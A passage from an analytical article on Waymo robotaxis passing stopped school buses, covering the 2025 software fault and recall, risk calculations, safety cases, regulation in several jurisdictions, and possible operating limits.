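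According to Waymo, a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced the fault behind its school-bus recall, so the miles driven before that date could not have revealed it. Koopman concludes that if the fault was new, the earlier miles did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses, and if it was old, Waymo either didn't know about it or knew and didn't fix it until the public complained.

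Updates can also change how assertively a car drives. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Waymo had begun to reprogram its cars to drive less passively. A more assertive car may detect people just as well but leave less room when someone steps out.

Miles driven before an update usually still have some value as evidence, since most of the software and all of the hardware usually stay the same. How much depends on what changed. An update to the passenger display should barely affect the evidence, but an update to how the car predicts other road users' intentions, like the one in August 2025, affects nearly every decision the car makes near people.

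### When should a company stand down?

Koopman mainly asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its cars commit violations that would get a human driver a ticket. In Austin, Waymo made that decision itself after the school district asked it to stop during school hours. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should take part in the decision. He also asks how anyone can know that a fault is fixed when a company says it is, since in his view two of Waymo's fixes for this problem had already failed.

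A reader suggested to Koopman that automated cars are worth accepting if they are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, and the net result is far fewer deaths and injuries. Koopman answered that it will be years before anyone knows the net result at scale. Until then, he expects society to compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time. He concedes that this may not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds.

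A rough calculation for Austin can test the two sides. Suppose that stopping Waymo's service during school hours would move 100,000 miles a week to human drivers. According to Waymo's page, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars have 0.52, so the change would cause about 0.27 more injury crashes a week. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars illegally passed about 1.5 school buses a week. 18% of those passes would have to injure a child to do as much harm as stopping the service.

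That argument for keeping the cars on the road counts a child hit beside a school bus the same as an average injury crash, though many injury crashes are minor. If hitting a child is 100 times as bad, the break-even point falls from 18% to 0.18%, or about one pass in 550. The 32 passes reported in Austin and Atlanta by late January, none of which ended in a collision, put the risk per pass below about 9%, which rules out 18% but not 0.18%. The human drivers who took over the trips would also pass some stopped buses, and nobody knows how often. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', while Waymo claims that its updated cars do better.

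The calculation also assumes that Waymo had to choose between running as before and not running at all. Koopman lists alternatives, such as putting safety drivers in the cars during school hours or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from stopped buses. Either would have kept most of the benefit of the service. The fleet's good average is therefore an argument against shutting the fleet down, but not against restricting the part of the service with the fault.

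Waymo has accepted that reasoning elsewhere. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although, according to *Data*, NHTSA had no record of a Waymo crash at a freeway construction site in Phoenix. The school-bus violations had caused no crashes either. One difference is that a freeway pause disrupts service less, because a car can usually take another road. The pause that the Austin district wanted would cover more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours.

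A critic whom Schneier quotes compares robotaxis to a cancer drug trial, in which a company can't excuse deaths by pointing out that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. Drug trials do continue when some patients are harmed, so the comparison does not obviously favour a complete halt. But researchers commonly set rules in advance for when a trial must stop, and an independent board reviews the data. As far as the public record shows, Waymo's decision in Austin had neither safeguard.

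Koopman suggests something similar for states, a points system like the one for human drivers. After repeated dangerous violations, a company would have to stop operating or avoid certain conditions. The system would need to account for fleet size. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, about as far as 1,600 average American drivers travel in a year, so a limit meant for one person would take almost any fleet off the road. It would be fairer to count points per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus.

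The same measure could be used to decide when a service restarts. Until then, the fleet could keep encountering school buses with a safety driver in each car, ready to brake. The service could restart after a set number of encounters, such as 3,000, in which the software never tried to pass the bus. The count would start over whenever an update changed the relevant software.

### A safety case for a stopped school bus

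Crash statistics describe what has already happened, so a company also has to explain, before it removes the human driver, why it expects its cars to be safe. It can do this with a safety case, which divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo says it prepares a safety case to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and uses its fleet statistics only to check that judgement afterwards.

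Two standards guide this work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but doesn't recognise a crouching child. Developers who follow it reduce the known situations in which this happens and search for unknown ones. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should cover, including how the company will find out after launch if one of its claims was wrong. Koopman led the drafting of its first version, published in 2020. Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate or crash rate, so a company has to choose its own limits and defend them.

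Suppose the main claim is that the car will not hit a child near a stopped school bus. The table outlines how a company might support that claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises active bus signals while it can still stop | Miss rates from real encounters, checked against the buses' own cameras, by light and angle | In Atlanta, Waymo said its car could not see the lights or stop arm |
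| It stops and stays stopped until the signals end | Illegal passes per encounter for each software version | The August 2025 release told cars to clear the way |
| A remote agent cannot wrongly release it | Agents' error rate on past cases with known answers | An agent answered "No" on 12 January 2026 |
| If it passes anyway, it avoids any child | Track tests with a child dummy that comes out from in front of a bus | The bus hides the child |
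| The company notices violations and acts on them | An independent count and a stand-down rule set in advance | The Austin count came from the school district's cameras |

The second claim is the weakest, because the record contradicts it most directly. A better detector would not have prevented the recalled fault, so the evidence for this claim has to include tests of how the stop rule interacts with every other rule the car follows, as well as tests of whether the car recognises the bus.

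When the second claim fails, the argument depends on the fourth. In the recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo writes that the sensors used to detect and avoid people "remained fully functional" during the illegal passes. But working sensors can't detect a child hidden behind a bus. By the formula in the previous section, a car passing 1.5 metres from the bus would have to drive at 11 mph or less to be sure of avoiding a child who ran out.

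The company could estimate the remaining risk by multiplying three rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car illegally passes 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, a child is about to enter its path in 1 in 50 of those passes, and the car fails to avoid the child 1 time in 10. It would then hit a child once in 500,000 encounters with stopped buses, or about once every three years at 3,000 encounters a week. If the bus hides the child so often that the car fails half the time, it would hit a child about once every eight months. The estimate is only as accurate as the rates used, but the company can use it to decide which rate to measure next. In this example, that is how often the car would fail to avoid a child coming out from behind the bus, which track tests could establish without endangering anyone.

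A safety case has a weakness too, because the company making the claim also chooses the evidence. Independent assessors can reduce this problem if they are free to look for flaws in the argument. Waymo says it has its process analysed independently, and its September 2026 post (Waymo, 2026) links to a paper on the acceptance criteria it uses before deployment. Waymo does not appear to have published a safety case covering school buses that outsiders could examine for such flaws.

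### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, a company doesn't have to prove to the federal government that its cars can detect a child. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. No standard now in force tests whether a driverless car recognises pedestrians or obeys signs, since the braking rule for new cars won't apply for years. Koopman proposes a federal road test that would cover school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He says it would not prove a car safe but would keep out clearly incapable ones and make recalls easier to justify.

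NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, which brings the reports closer to police data. The requirement covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone.

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and one from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The department can suspend or restrict a permit it has issued, as it did with Cruise in October 2023. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news item, reports that in November the department barred Waymo from the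 state's freeways after its cars had entered sections closed for roadworks. If that is right, California stopped the affected service and let the rest continue, which is what the Austin district wanted for school hours.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than Waymo's comparison, whose baseline includes careless and drunk drivers. The act also lets the government suspend a car's authorisation. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 the system doesn't yet apply to ordinary commercial services.

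A European Union regulation adopted in 2022 lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles before they go on sale, at first in limited numbers. The system has to obey local traffic rules and respond to other road users, and the manufacturer has to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles. Proving it from mileage alone would take 750 million miles without a death, so authorities have to rely mainly on audits and tests. All new cars in the EU have also needed automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026, years before the American deadline.

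Many countries, though not the United States, approve vehicles under shared UN regulations. Regulation 152 covers emergency braking for pedestrians, and Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways and similar roads, where there should be no pedestrians or stop signs. A broader regulation on automated driving, based on safety cases and audits, was due for a vote in June 2026 and would not take effect before 2027.

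### Comparing practical limits

Regulators and companies can also restrict when, where and how the cars drive. These limits are quicker to impose than a new standard, but each helps with only some failures.

| Limit | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No service in school hours | Nearly all illegal passes of school buses | Collisions with children at other times |
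| Lower speed near schools | Many collisions with children who run out, and severe injuries in others | Illegal passes |
| Required sensors | Some misses in darkness, glare or fog | Wrong decisions about objects the car has detected |
| Staffed remote assistance | Some errors when the car is unsure | Errors when the car is wrongly sure, or the agent is wrong |
| Wider incident reporting | Repeated faults that nobody outside the company knows about | The first incident |

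The school-hour exclusion is the most certain of these to work, but it also restricts service the most, because it removes trips that have nothing to do with school buses. Excluding only the streets where a bus is running would remove far fewer trips, but it would depend on accurate bus locations, and a car already on the street would still have to recognise the bus.

Lower speeds would have helped in Santa Monica, but they don't prevent a car from illegally passing a bus, and a car that does so at 15 mph may still hit someone.

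Requiring lidar has become easier to defend on cost. The New Republic reports that some lidar sensors now cost as little as $200, compared with more than $50,000 a decade ago. But Waymo's cars had lidar when they passed the buses, as Uber's did in Tempe, and a rule that requires a sensor doesn't test how well the software uses it. A more useful rule would require that a car detect a child-sized dummy at a set distance in darkness and glare, and let the company choose the equipment.

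Staffing requirements for remote assistance have a similar weakness. Waymo says an independent audit found its programme in line with industry best practice, but for school buses the important measure is how often agents give a wrong answer that lets a stopped car proceed. A company could measure this by mixing old cases with known answers into the agents' work.

Reporting is the least burdensome requirement, and it makes the other limits easier to judge. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month, location and type of operation, along with crash data that researchers can use without reading hundreds of accounts. That would allow comparisons between companies, but it would still leave out illegal passes of stopped buses. To cover these, companies would also need to report violations and how many stopped buses their cars had encountered.

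Someone other than the operator must also count the times a car fails to stop for a school bus, because the car's own records leave out any bus it never recognised. Austin's school buses have cameras, but according to Koopman, the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to catch a car failing to stop. He suggests that school districts consider installing cameras when robotaxis arrive.
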